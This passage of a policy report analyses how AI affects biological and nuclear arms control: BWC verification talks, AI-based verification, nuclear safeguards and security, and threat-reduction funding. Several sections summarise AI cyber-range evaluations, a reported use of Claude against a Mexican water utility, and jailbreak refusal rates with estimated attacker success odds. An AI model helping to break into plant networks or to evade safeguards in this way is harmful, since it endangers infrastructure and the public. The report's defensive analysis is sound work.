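Governments spent much of the 1990s trying to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). In 1994, a special conference set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate further measures, and the group went on to draft a binding protocol. One draft covered declarations of agents and equipment, investigations in the field and at facilities, and the protection of confidential information. It also included a questionnaire about where to put the headquarters of a future BWC organisation.

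Negotiators in the BWC Ad Hoc Group disagreed about whether they could define the terms in Article I, which contains the basic ban. Some argued that definitions would improperly amend the treaty, while others argued that verification was impossible without them. In July 2001, the United States rejected the protocol, arguing that it would not catch a determined cheat and would expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The negotiations then collapsed.

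The American objections were partly political, but a ban on biological weapons is harder to verify than one on chemical weapons. A chemical arsenal usually requires tonnes of material and a plant to make it, whereas a biological programme can start from a tiny sample because microbes multiply. One bacterium that divides every half hour could in theory have more than a billion descendants after 15 hours, so an inspector who measured the contents of a freezer would learn little. Most dangerous pathogens also occur in nature, many hospitals and universities have good reasons to keep them, and the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons.

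An inspector would have to judge purpose, using evidence such as who ordered the work, how much was produced and whether that amount fits the stated aim. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the analyst Richard Guthrie, notes that diplomats rarely mention the general purpose criterion directly, although it is central to how verification might work.

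In place of inspections, the parties have exchanged yearly reports, known as confidence-building measures, since 1987. Governments list their high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks of disease, but nobody checks whether the reports are true. For most of the system's history, fewer than half of the parties submitted a report, and in recent years only a little over half have.

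The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) proposes more training, permission to submit partial reports as a first step, and a review of the forms starting in 2027. The review would be a good opportunity to add questions about automated laboratories and AI design tools in biodefence programmes. Governments would probably be more willing to answer such questions than to admit inspectors, though a state with something to hide could leave them blank.

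### Four years of talks

In 2022, the treaty's Ninth Review Conference created the Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention. It covers seven areas:

- international cooperation and assistance under Article X
- developments in science and technology
- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
- national implementation
- help for countries exposed to biological attack, under Article VII
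- organisation, institutions and money

The BWC Working Group had 60 working days over four years, and it decides by consensus. The conference had hoped for a final report by the end of 2025, but delegates were on page 21 of a 29-page draft when that December's session closed (CBW Events, 2025). By the end of an extra session in February 2026, they had agreed, at least informally, on about 75% of the text. That figure rose to 93.5% by the end of the August session, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

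These percentages probably make success look closer than it was. All the agreements are provisional, so if the report as a whole fails, no government has to stand by any part of it. On the first day of the August session, several delegations refused to confirm wording that they had accepted in informal talks. The chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, sent everyone home early to "think about if they want to be serious". Guthrie found that the vast majority of delegations broadly supported the draft, and named Iran and Russia as the two that had raised objections in recent sessions. The United States also withheld its agreement on several passages.

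### A science body that could study AI

The most useful part of the package for AI is a proposed Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism. Meyer opened the August session by pointing to recent reports of AI-designed viruses, and warned of a gap between such capabilities and governments' ability to prevent misuse. The mechanism would have three parts:

| Body | Members | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Review Group | One expert from each party that nominates one | A first assessment of each topic, at a four-day meeting every year |
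| Reporting Committee | Up to 25 experts, serving as individuals | Findings and recommendations, at two three-day meetings a year |
| Temporary working groups | Up to 15 experts, including outsiders | Close study of one narrow question |

The mechanism would only advise. It could tell governments which AI tools raise the risk of biological weapons, which could help with vaccines or verification, and how different countries regulate these tools. It could not require developers to hand over models or test results. Its reports would go to every party, so AI companies and security institutes could safely share only summaries with it.

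It would also be slow. If an open-weight model released in March 2028 made it much easier to redesign a virus, the October 2025 draft would allow the parties' annual meeting to assign the topic that December, provided it fell within a broad theme that the Review Conference had chosen. The Review Group would meet by about March 2029, the Reporting Committee would follow, and governments would receive the report in December 2029, 21 months and several model generations after the release.

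A temporary working group could move faster. In February, delegates agreed that such a group would normally meet after 60 days' notice, or sooner if its members consented. But under the draft, the parties would approve each group by a silence procedure, so an objection from any one of the 189 could stop it. Some delegations wanted to leave the decision to the Review Conference, which meets only every five years, so approval could take years. A standing group on AI and biology, set up in 2027, would avoid repeating this argument after every worrying AI release.

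The October 2025 draft would enlarge the Implementation Support Unit from four people to seven. Elsewhere, it assigns three new staff to the science mechanism alone. If these are the same three posts, none of the new staff would be available for the other new tasks. Delegates have since agreed on a larger unit but left the numbers blank.

Delegates still disagree about how the experts would make decisions. Under the October 2025 draft, the experts would adopt reports by consensus but include minority views, which seems right for science. If "consensus" came to mean that everyone must accept a single text, an expert under pressure from one government could remove an inconvenient finding about AI. In August, Russia repeatedly declined to confirm other passages until delegates settled a disputed paragraph.

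The August session did settle how often the mechanism should report. Russia argued that scientific advice belonged at the Review Conference, according to the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, an automatic transcript. The British delegate replied that saving up five annual reports "seriously undermines the value of that scientific advice". The next day, delegates agreed that the Review Group would report to governments every year and that the Review Conference would also get a five-year compilation.

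Participants did not agree on how to handle conflicts of interest, which would matter a great deal for AI because many of the people who understand biological models work for companies that build them. Canada pointed out that scientists routinely declare such interests. Meyer asked whether the scientist or the nominating country would be blamed if an expert lied, and India suggested making the declarations voluntary. The United States argued that experience in industry should not disqualify anyone, but that governments should know about it when they weigh the advice. The International Science Council's *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) also recommends an independent body that includes recognised experts and can call on others as needed.

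### The dispute over transfers

Article III of the BWC forbids states to help anyone acquire biological weapons, while Article X commits them to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Some importing countries want a way to challenge refused export licences, but exporting countries insist on keeping the final decision. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes the subject as deeply contested even after the August session.

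India and Norway led the search for a compromise. According to a United Nations transcript, they borrowed wording from earlier BWC conferences and from the chemical treaty. Delegates agreed on most of one paragraph about restrictions on transfers. They then argued over whether a new advisory group on cooperation "may", "should" or "will" report on its work. The United States wanted "may" and Iran preferred "will".

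Disputes over wording like these can also delay the science mechanism, because some delegations insist that it and a parallel cooperation mechanism have equal prominence. AI could make the disagreement worse. If supplier countries start to require licences for biological design tools, buyers who are refused will have a new grievance to raise in Geneva. In return, exporters could, for example, offer access to screened tools through a supervised online service, which would give foreign laboratories the scientific benefit without giving them the model weights.

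### The last session and the 2027 conference

The final session opened on 7 December 2026, with delegates still negotiating the report, and was due to end on 11 December. In a video message, Guterres urged them to agree on the report that week and said that technology was "outpacing the institutional capacity to govern it", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*.

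Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding", according to a United Nations transcript. Guthrie heard individual delegates wonder whether to move the work to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which has no equivalent of the disputed Article X. The Protocol might suit investigations of attacks and some scientific advice, but it would suit verification poorly because it bans only the use of the weapons.

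Even a successful session would produce only recommendations. The Tenth Review Conference, due in 2027, would have to adopt four things by consensus:

- the decisions creating the science and cooperation mechanisms, with their rules
- the science mechanism's first themes and the members of its Reporting Committee
- a larger support unit and the budget for it
- a new working group on compliance and verification

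The second item has a timing problem. Under an idea that gained support in February, the mechanism's chair would compile the list of committee members before the conference, but the mechanism will not exist until the conference creates it. Delegates would therefore need a one-off arrangement. Meyer wants the conference to start the new bodies immediately, because any process that needs another conference's approval would have to wait until 2032.

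Verification will probably take at least that long. Under the October 2025 draft, the new group would study declarations, on-site checks, investigations and a possible permanent organisation, and report to the 2032 conference. In February, the United States proposed limiting the group to Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require their destruction. Others objected that this would leave out other prohibitions, such as the ban on transfers, and some also wanted to include Article X. By the end of August, delegates had agreed on almost all the topics.

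### The American proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025, US President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The United States had itself ended the previous attempt at verification. The speech gave no design, budget or timetable for the new system. In CBW Events' accounts of the 2026 sessions, the American delegation discusses the scope of verification and whether it should be legally binding, but presents no plan for an AI verification system.

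A system of this kind could draw on several sources of data:

- governments' yearly reports
- scientific papers, patents, research grants and job advertisements
- trade and customs records
- satellite images of laboratories
- disease reports and published genome sequences
- flagged DNA orders, if governments agreed to share them

Software would mainly be used to find contradictions between a country's declarations and other evidence. Suppose a country reports one high-security laboratory, but its scientists publish work that would require a second, and customs data show specialised air filters going to a military site. Software could bring these facts together from documents in several languages, and an analyst could then look for an innocent explanation, such as a hospital under construction. If the analyst found none, another government could ask for clarification under Article V of the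 Biological Weapons Convention, which provides for consultations.

Supporters have a reasonable case. Software can read everything the world publishes about biology, which is too much for four officials. Remote analysis also avoids the objection the United States raised in 2001, that inspectors would see trade secrets. The system could run all year, and it might deter some cheating because a weapons programme would be harder to staff and equip unnoticed.

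The sceptics' case seems stronger if the system is supposed to give verdicts. Only a few secret programmes have become public in any detail, including the Soviet Union's, Iraq's and South Africa's, and all of them predate modern biotechnology. Developers would have too few examples to train the software or measure its error rate. A careful government would also keep its programme out of journals and customs records, or plant misleading data. And parties are unlikely to trust a system that one of them built, particularly if it relies on secret intelligence they cannot check.

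As in DNA screening, false alarms would probably far outnumber correct detections. If five of 10,000 laboratories hid weapons work, a system that caught four of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would produce about 100 false alarms, so only one flag in 26 would be correct. Each false alarm could become an accusation against a government, whereas a DNA supplier can clear one with a phone call.

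False or unproven accusations have done lasting damage. In 1981, the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of attacking people in Southeast Asia with toxins known as "yellow rain". A UN team could not confirm the accusation, and scientists later found that much of the yellow material was bee droppings full of pollen. In 2022, Russia alleged that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine were doing weapons work and asked the Security Council to investigate. Only China voted with Russia, while three members voted against and ten abstained. A machine-generated list of suspicious laboratories would give governments material for many more such claims, and an innocent country that faced several of them might stop submitting reports.

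AI would be more useful for deciding which questions to ask. The parties could start by planting errors in old yearly reports and testing whether the software finds them and how many false alarms it raises. The October 2025 draft already encourages states to run trials of verification methods and share the results. Several governments should have access to the software and its data, and its output should lead only to confidential questions. The software would not replace site visits, because analysis cannot show what is in a particular freezer.

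### The Secretary-General's Mechanism

The UN can investigate a suspected biological attack without a Security Council vote. The General Assembly gave the Secretary-General this power in 1987, and the Council endorsed it the following year. Any UN member may report a suspected chemical or biological attack, and the Secretary-General then decides whether to send a team. The OPCW now handles most chemical cases.

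The Secretary-General's Mechanism has no inspectors or laboratories of its own. Governments nominate experts and laboratories for rosters maintained by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, and the Secretary-General picks a team from them when a case arises. This costs little between cases, but the biological laboratories have no equivalent of the OPCW's system of regular tests and designation, so a country that disliked a result could challenge the laboratory's competence.

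| Period | Place | Did investigators confirm chemical weapons use? |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–88 | Iran–Iraq war (the first missions predate the 1987 mandate) | Yes, including mustard gas |
| 1992 | Mozambique | No |
| 1992 | Azerbaijan | No |
| 2013 | Syria | Yes, including sarin |

No mission under the mechanism has yet investigated a biological attack.

The Syrian case shows the mechanism's strengths and limits. Syria's government asked for an investigation in March 2013, but disputes over access kept the team out until August. Three days after it arrived, rockets carrying sarin struck the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. The team reached the area within a week, took samples, interviewed survivors and confirmed the use of sarin by mid-September. It did not say who was responsible, because its mandate covered only whether an attack had happened. The Security Council set up a separate body in 2015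 to identify perpetrators in Syria, but Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017.

A delay of several months could ruin a biological investigation, because in that time patients recover or die, families bury the dead, and the microbe keeps mutating. Investigators would also have to rule out a natural outbreak, which is rarely a concern with sarin.

In October 2026, Russia and 17 other countries called on Guterres to review the mechanism, according to *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The technical procedures predate AI-designed genomes, so there is a good argument for updating them. Reopening the rules on who can start an investigation would be riskier, because the absence of a veto is the mechanism's greatest advantage.

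### Proving that AI helped

Investigators would not need to show that AI was involved to establish a breach, since biological attacks are illegal however the attacker prepared them. They would want to know for other reasons. If a particular model helped, its developer could close the gap before someone else used it, and the model's records might lead to the attacker. The evidence would be spread among many people:

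| Question | Possible evidence | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Was the outbreak deliberate? | Pattern of cases, remains of a device | Health authorities, UN team |
| Did someone engineer the microbe? | Its genome, compared with known strains | Laboratories and sequence databases |
| Did a design tool produce the sequence? | A match with the tool's saved output, or a hidden mark | The tool's developer or user |
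| Did a chatbot give advice? | Conversations and account details | The AI company, the suspect's devices |
| Who did it? | DNA orders, purchases, witnesses | Suppliers and police |

The genome of a microbe used in a suspected attack could help investigators detect the use of AI design tools, but not of chatbots. A stretch of DNA unlike any known in nature might suggest that software designed it, though it could also have come from a skilled biologist or an unknown natural strain. Even a close match with a tool's saved output would not prove that the attacker used the tool if both had started from the same published virus. If a language model only explained why an experiment had failed, the microbe would carry no trace of the conversation.

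The answer would then depend on what the developer had kept. The most useful records would be:

- **Account details:** who opened the account, how they paid and where they logged in.
- **Flagged conversations:** the requests, answers and uploaded files, along with what staff did about them.
- **The model version:** a preserved copy of the weights and safety settings, so that investigators could repeat a request and see what the model would have answered.
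- **Fingerprints of designed sequences:** short codes calculated from overlapping pieces of each design. Some would still match after the microbe had mutated, and the company would not have to store the designs themselves.

American DNA suppliers will have to keep their records for at least eight years under the new federal policy. A similar period would make sense for flagged conversations about biology, because a weapons project can take years. Keeping every conversation for that long would create an enormous store of private information about people who had done nothing wrong. But keeping only flagged ones would leave no record of an attacker who fooled the filters.

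Governments could reduce this problem with preservation orders. As soon as the Secretary-General opened an investigation, countries with large AI developers would order those companies to stop deleting records from the relevant months, and a court would decide later what investigators could read. Many countries already have such powers for ordinary crimes, and the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime lets its members request preservation from one another. The UN team cannot compel a company to do anything, so governments would need to make these arrangements before an attack. Preservation orders would not help if the attacker had run an open-weight model privately, because the only record might be on the attacker's computer.

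## Protecting nuclear material and facilities

A nuclear weapons programme needs kilograms of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, while a biological one can grow from a tiny sample. Only states have ever built the costly plants that make these nuclear materials, so a terrorist group would have to steal the material or buy it from someone who had stolen it. A chatbot's help with bomb physics would matter less than access to the material, because much of that physics has been public for decades. *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a study by the US National Academies, describes limiting the number of weapons and the availability of weapons-usable material as the cornerstone of managing this threat for three decades.

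Knowledge matters more to a government that already has enrichment plants than to others, because its engineers could use AI to solve production problems. AI used by anyone else is dangerous mainly if it helps them get past the guards, computers and paperwork that protect nuclear material.

### How inspectors keep track of material

Under IAEA safeguards, a government declares the nuclear material each plant holds. Inspectors then count, weigh and sample the material, and between visits they rely on cameras and tamper-evident seals. Analysts in Vienna compare the results with satellite images and other information.

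The IAEA says 191 states had safeguards agreements in force in mid-2025. That year the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

The resulting conclusions vary in strength. For 2024, the IAEA drew a conclusion for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. The other 15 still had an outdated type of agreement that exempts countries with little nuclear material from most checks. An ordinary conclusion usually means only that declared material stayed in peaceful use. A "broader conclusion" means inspectors also found no sign of undeclared material. In a statement, the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, counted 75 states with a broader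 conclusion and 63 that the agency is still evaluating.

Before the American strikes of June 2025, the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. A year after the strikes, the agency's inspectors still had no access to some key sites, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog raises ‘proliferation’ fears over Iran sites* (2026). Software can search satellite images of such sites for new tunnels or lorries, but it cannot measure how much uranium they hold.

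### Guarding against thieves and saboteurs

Safeguards can reveal a theft only after it has happened. Each government is responsible for preventing theft, and the main treaty on the subject is the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material. The original version, in force since 1987, dealt mostly with international transport. A 2005 amendment, which took effect in 2016 and has more than 130 parties, requires states to protect civilian material in use, in storage and in domestic transport, along with the facilities that hold it.

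The amended convention also makes sabotage a crime. The offence includes interfering with a plant's operation when the offender knows this is likely to cause serious harm through radiation, so it covers a cyberattack, with or without AI. However, the convention has no inspectors and excludes military material, which makes up most of the world's weapons-usable stock.

The IAEA publishes detailed security guidance, which is advisory unless a country writes it into law. Under this guidance, a regulator defines the attackers that a plant must resist, including their numbers, weapons, skills and possible help from insiders. The operator then designs its guards, barriers and computer defences to match. If a regulator assumed that only a state could assemble a team of expert hackers, AI may have made that assumption obsolete. Regulators can correct this without amending any treaty, because the convention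 already calls for protection based on each state's current assessment of the threat.

According to NTI (2025), key players used to oppose including cybersecurity in nuclear security, but the idea now has general support.

The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database shows how material goes missing. Governments report cases voluntarily, and IAEA's *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)* explains how the agency groups them by likely intent. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) summarises the latest figures, which come from 145 countries:

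| Incidents, 1993–2025 | Number or share |
|---|---|
| All reported incidents | 4,626 |
| Likely connected with trafficking or malicious use | 359 (nearly 8%) |
| Intent undetermined | 24% |
| Likely unconnected with trafficking or malicious use | 68% |

The IAEA (2025) judged that only three of the 147 incidents reported in 2024 were likely to involve trafficking or malicious use. Most cases in its database concern radioactive sources, such as those in medical and industrial equipment, which could contaminate an area but cannot fuel a nuclear bomb. The database also omits thefts that nobody noticed or that a government did not disclose.

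Of 730 thefts and attempted thefts of material, more than half occurred during authorised transport, and in the past decade the share was nearly 70%, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). A thief using AI would probably gain more from learning a lorry's schedule than from breaking into a reactor's computers, so delivery schedules deserve the same protection as plant systems.

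### The Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism

Until 2022, the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism let countries practise for such threats together. Presidents Vladimir Putin and George W. Bush announced it at the G8 summit in St Petersburg on 15 July 2006. Members held joint exercises and shared methods for detecting smuggled material, tracing its origin and responding to an attack. NTI's *Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism (GICNT)* lists 90 members, though the usual count is 89.

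The initiative depended on joint American and Russian leadership, which broke down after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It was still suspended in August 2025, when NTI attributed the suspension to the failure of that leadership. Its members have therefore lost the most obvious place to rehearse a response to an AI-assisted theft with both the United States and Russia. Smaller groups can run similar exercises, but Russia, which holds one of the world's largest stocks of weapons-usable material, is unlikely to attend.

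### What AI systems can do to a computer network

The strongest evidence that AI can perform an adversary's tasks is for cyberattack. Testers measure this ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into and move through. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described the first model to take over a small company network from start to finish. The same model failed on Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial controls, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems before reaching the controls. A later version solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

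The British institute then built a much harder range called Zero Energy, which represents the network of an imaginary company doing sensitive commercial research. Its designers left no deliberate way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

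The conditions favoured the attacker in several ways, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out:

- The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.
- The network had automatic security controls, but no staff were watching for intruders or responding to them.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, though no passwords.
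- The network was smaller than most companies', with no cloud systems or real users.

The models also worked without internet access, and the institute regards the result as a minimum estimate of their ability.

This evidence does not show that an attack on a nuclear plant would succeed. Zero Energy is an office network, whereas the computers that protect a reactor usually run on separate systems, often with one-way links that let data out but not commands in. Many plants also have protective equipment that works without software. Security staff may notice an intruder during a 15-hour attack, and the intruder would need to understand that plant's machinery to cause a serious accident. Stealing fuel would still require people to enter the building and carry it out.

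Nuclear facilities can be vulnerable to cyberattack even when they are disconnected from the internet. The Stuxnet malware damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, which had no internet connection, before researchers discovered it in 2010. Skilled state teams probably spent years on that operation, and the concern now is that AI could reduce the time and skill needed for parts of such work.

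*AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes eight scenarios in an isolated laboratory run by the consulting firm Booz Allen. The scenarios used industrial equipment, which makes them more relevant to nuclear plants than tests on office networks. The AI agents met every objective, and one run went from a break-in at the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. These results weaken any argument that unfamiliar industrial systems would confuse a model, but they do not show how the agents would cope with a reactor's separate protection systems.

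In January 2026, an attacker used Claude extensively while breaking into a water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. The attacker found the system that linked the offices to the plant and tried to guess its password. The attempt failed, as IANS Research's *Hackers Used Anthropic’s Claude to Target Mexican Water Utility, Researchers Say* (2026) explains, but only a single password protected the link. Models have improved considerably since then, so the failure offers limited reassurance.

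An attacker might also disrupt a plant without touching its controls. The IAEA (2026) told its board that a drone strike on 17 May 2026 damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah nuclear power plant in the United Arab Emirates, and that the plant then needed its backup diesel generators. A cyberattack on the surrounding grid could have the same effect. Operators should therefore include the grid company in their exercises, even if the reactor's own computers are well protected.

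### How much safeguards and defenders help

Developers' safeguards stop many attempts at misuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each trick had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried ten would have a 59% chance of at least one success. The real chance could be lower, because OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, or higher if the attacker learned from each refusal.

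Such limits do nothing about other models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, which it attributes largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap, capable open models or access bought from illegal resellers. According to the agency, none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Ordinary precautions, such as installing updates promptly and requiring more than one password to reach plant systems from the office network, should therefore stop many of these attacks. Operators have reason to take these precautions soon, because NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns that Britain could face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

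The hardest targets still seem to be out of reach. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation on real software and hardware, the model's success rate on "Hard" challenges was 39%, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top "Elite" category.

Defenders can use the same AI tools. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how researchers at a US national laboratory used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, far faster than they could have without it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 ways in which AI might affect cyber conflict and finds no single answer to whether AI favours attack or defence. Nuclear operators may be at a disadvantage while both sides are adopting AI, because an attacker can use a new model the day it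 appears, while a plant may need its regulator's approval to change safety-related software.

A sensible next step would be to repeat the Zero Energy test on a simulated nuclear plant defended by a real security team. Testers could give the results to regulators in confidence.

### Deceiving guards, inspectors and suppliers

AI can also imitate people. In 2024, the engineering firm Arup confirmed that an employee in Hong Kong had sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were AI-generated copies of colleagues. An imitated voice might similarly persuade a guard to open a gate or a dispatcher to change a lorry's route. The best defences are long-established procedures in which the guard calls the supervisor back on a known number and at least two people must authorise any movement of nuclear material.

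IAEA cameras digitally sign their images, which makes inspectors harder to deceive. A government would also have to falsify its accounts, seals and samples so that they all agreed. AI could help it keep false claims consistent across thousands of documents, but could not easily produce a physical sample to match.

Buyers using false identities are a greater danger for radioactive sources than for bomb material, which no company sells on the open market. In 2022, GAO investigators reported using shell companies and forged licences to buy radioactive material from two American suppliers. They did not need AI, but it would make the forgeries and the companies' websites quicker to produce. A supplier can prevent such purchases by checking each licence directly with the regulator. A state buying parts for its own enrichment plant could use similar front companies, as the network behind the *BBC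 China* shipment did. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's controls would be its first obstacle.

### How the IAEA uses AI

The IAEA has several uses for AI in safeguards, including the declaration-processing system that the OPCW's advisers want to copy. According to the IAEA's *Emerging Technologies Workshop*, its safeguards department brought in outside experts from 27 to 29 January 2025 to look for other uses. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* lists advanced analytical tools, including AI, among the priorities for which the agency seeks money.

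The clearest result so far comes from video review at Euratom, the EU's own safeguards authority. *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?*, published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on 19 May 2026, reports that a new AI tool cuts the number of events inspectors have to review by hand by 98% without missing anything that matters. IAEA staff have worked with the Centre on software for training such models. Rocha, Ruuska and colleagues explain that no ready-made models exist for this kind of image, so inspectors need a way to train one interactively.

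A government that wanted to cheat could try to learn which scenes the software discards and make a theft look like one of them. Inspectors could guard against this by watching a random sample of discarded scenes and by staging suspicious movements to see whether the software flags them. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, said in a speech that AI "still needs a human to make sure it is right", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA hosts first AI nuclear symposium*.

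The agency's work on AI in nuclear security is at an earlier stage. Digital Watch's *IAEA launches initiative to protect AI in nuclear facilities* describes a research project on plants' own AI systems, which an attacker could mislead with manipulated data. Researchers will look for weaknesses, develop protections and design training. Operators must decide what to connect before the results are available. VCDNP (2026) also examines the risks from commercial and open-source AI and from the networked sensors and devices now common in industry. Letting an AI system recommend maintenance is much less risky than letting it unlock doors or dismiss alarms.

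### The NPT conference and nuclear command

AI came up at NPT meetings before the 2026 review conference, but *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process* (Alvira, 2026) found the discussions vague. Alvira proposed that the conference begin with technical subjects, such as AI for safeguards, because starting with nuclear command would provoke resistance. The advice was sound, but it dates from February, and it is uncertain whether delegates followed it. A review conference cannot amend the treaty in any case, and those of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document.

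States' use of AI in nuclear command is a separate problem from AI-enabled misuse, because the weapons already exist and the issue is who decides to fire them. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In its account of Xi's meeting with President Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026, China said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this, according to Voice of America (November 2026). At a UN conference on 4 December, the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states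 to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the conference, according to Associated Press' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

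## Paying for prevention and training in other countries

A country can join every treaty and still lack the money or staff to guard a reactor, license exports or investigate a suspicious laboratory. Paying for such work abroad is known as threat reduction. The broadest multinational effort to do so is the Global Partnership Against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction. When G8 leaders launched it in 2002, they pledged to raise up to $20 billion over ten years, half of it from the United States.

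The first projects were mainly in Russia, where donors helped destroy chemical weapons, dismantle nuclear submarines, dispose of plutonium and find civilian work for weapons scientists. Chatham House's *Evaluation of the Global Partnership Against the Spread of Weapons and Materials* describes a shift towards biosecurity from 2014 and more effort in Africa and Ukraine since 2021.

The Partnership expelled Russia in 2014 after its invasion of Crimea, and now has 31 members. Global Affairs Canada's *Evaluation of the Weapons Threat Reduction Program (WTRP), 2018-19 to 2023-24* (2025), a review of one of the largest donors, describes how the break with Russia affected a project that was going to send uranium from Kazakhstan to Russia for disposal. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the partners secured the uranium where it was.

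### How members choose projects

Global Partnership members pay for projects individually, and the country holding the G7 presidency sets the year's priorities. Japan emphasised Resolution 1540 in 2023. Italy added both chemical accidents linked to climate change and the financing of weapons programmes in 2024, according to Davenport's *Global Partnership Identifies New Priorities* (2024).

Members meet twice a year as a working group with four sub-groups. Three cover nuclear and radiological security, biological security, and chemical security. The fourth deals with problems common to all these weapons, which the Global Partnership's *CBRN Security* lists as export controls, disinformation and new technologies, including AI.

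*Canada Announces Global Partnership Goals* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Global Partnership members supported 424 projects in 159 countries in 2024, but only 18 member states took part in carrying them out. In 2025, the total was 344 projects in 158 countries. *France Announces Priorities for Global Partnership* (Davenport, 2026) reports that nearly half of these concerned nuclear and radiological security and 56 concerned chemical security. These counts are a poor measure of the amount of work, because Canada's projects alone have ranged from C$7,000 to more than C$10 million.

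### From a request to a training centre

A government that needs help can approach a donor directly, go through an international organisation or send a request to the 1540 Committee. An organisation that could do the work then writes a proposal, which possible funders can see through the Partnership's matchmaking system. An interested member agrees a budget and targets with the organisation, and usually pays the organisation rather than the government that asked for help.

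Canada paid the World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS), a non-profit organisation in Vienna, to work with Thailand's nuclear regulator, the Office of Atoms for Peace. WINS began by identifying which skills and courses were missing, and Thai officials helped make the decisions. The first project ran from 2020–21 to 2022–23 and developed a national training centre for nuclear security. A second project, planned to run until 2024–25, extended the training to the rest of Southeast Asia and prepared more local trainers.

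Matchmaking works less well when few members can offer money. Organisations told Canada's evaluators that most funding came from a small group, especially Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom. Some had stopped submitting proposals because they did not expect to reach new funders. Canada also found many of its projects through existing partners and people who attended the same meetings, so it could easily overlook a small AI company or an unfamiliar government.

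The EU launched its own programme, the CBRN Centres of Excellence, in 2010. The centres are a network of regional offices and national teams, not laboratories. More than 60 partner countries assess their needs and draw up national plans, and the EU pays for projects that often serve several neighbours. These countries could add AI-enabled misuse to their existing plans and share a legal adviser or trainer.

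### The Wilton Park workshop

Canada brought AI into the Global Partnership's programme when it took the chair in 2025. The Partnership's *A Message from Canada as Incoming GP President for 2025* (2025) promised a strategy on disinformation, technology and trade controls. From 2 to 4 June, Canada gathered weapons specialists, technology companies and academics at Wilton Park, a British conference centre for diplomats. The Stimson Center, a research organisation in Washington, wrote the background paper, *A Critical Juncture* (2025).

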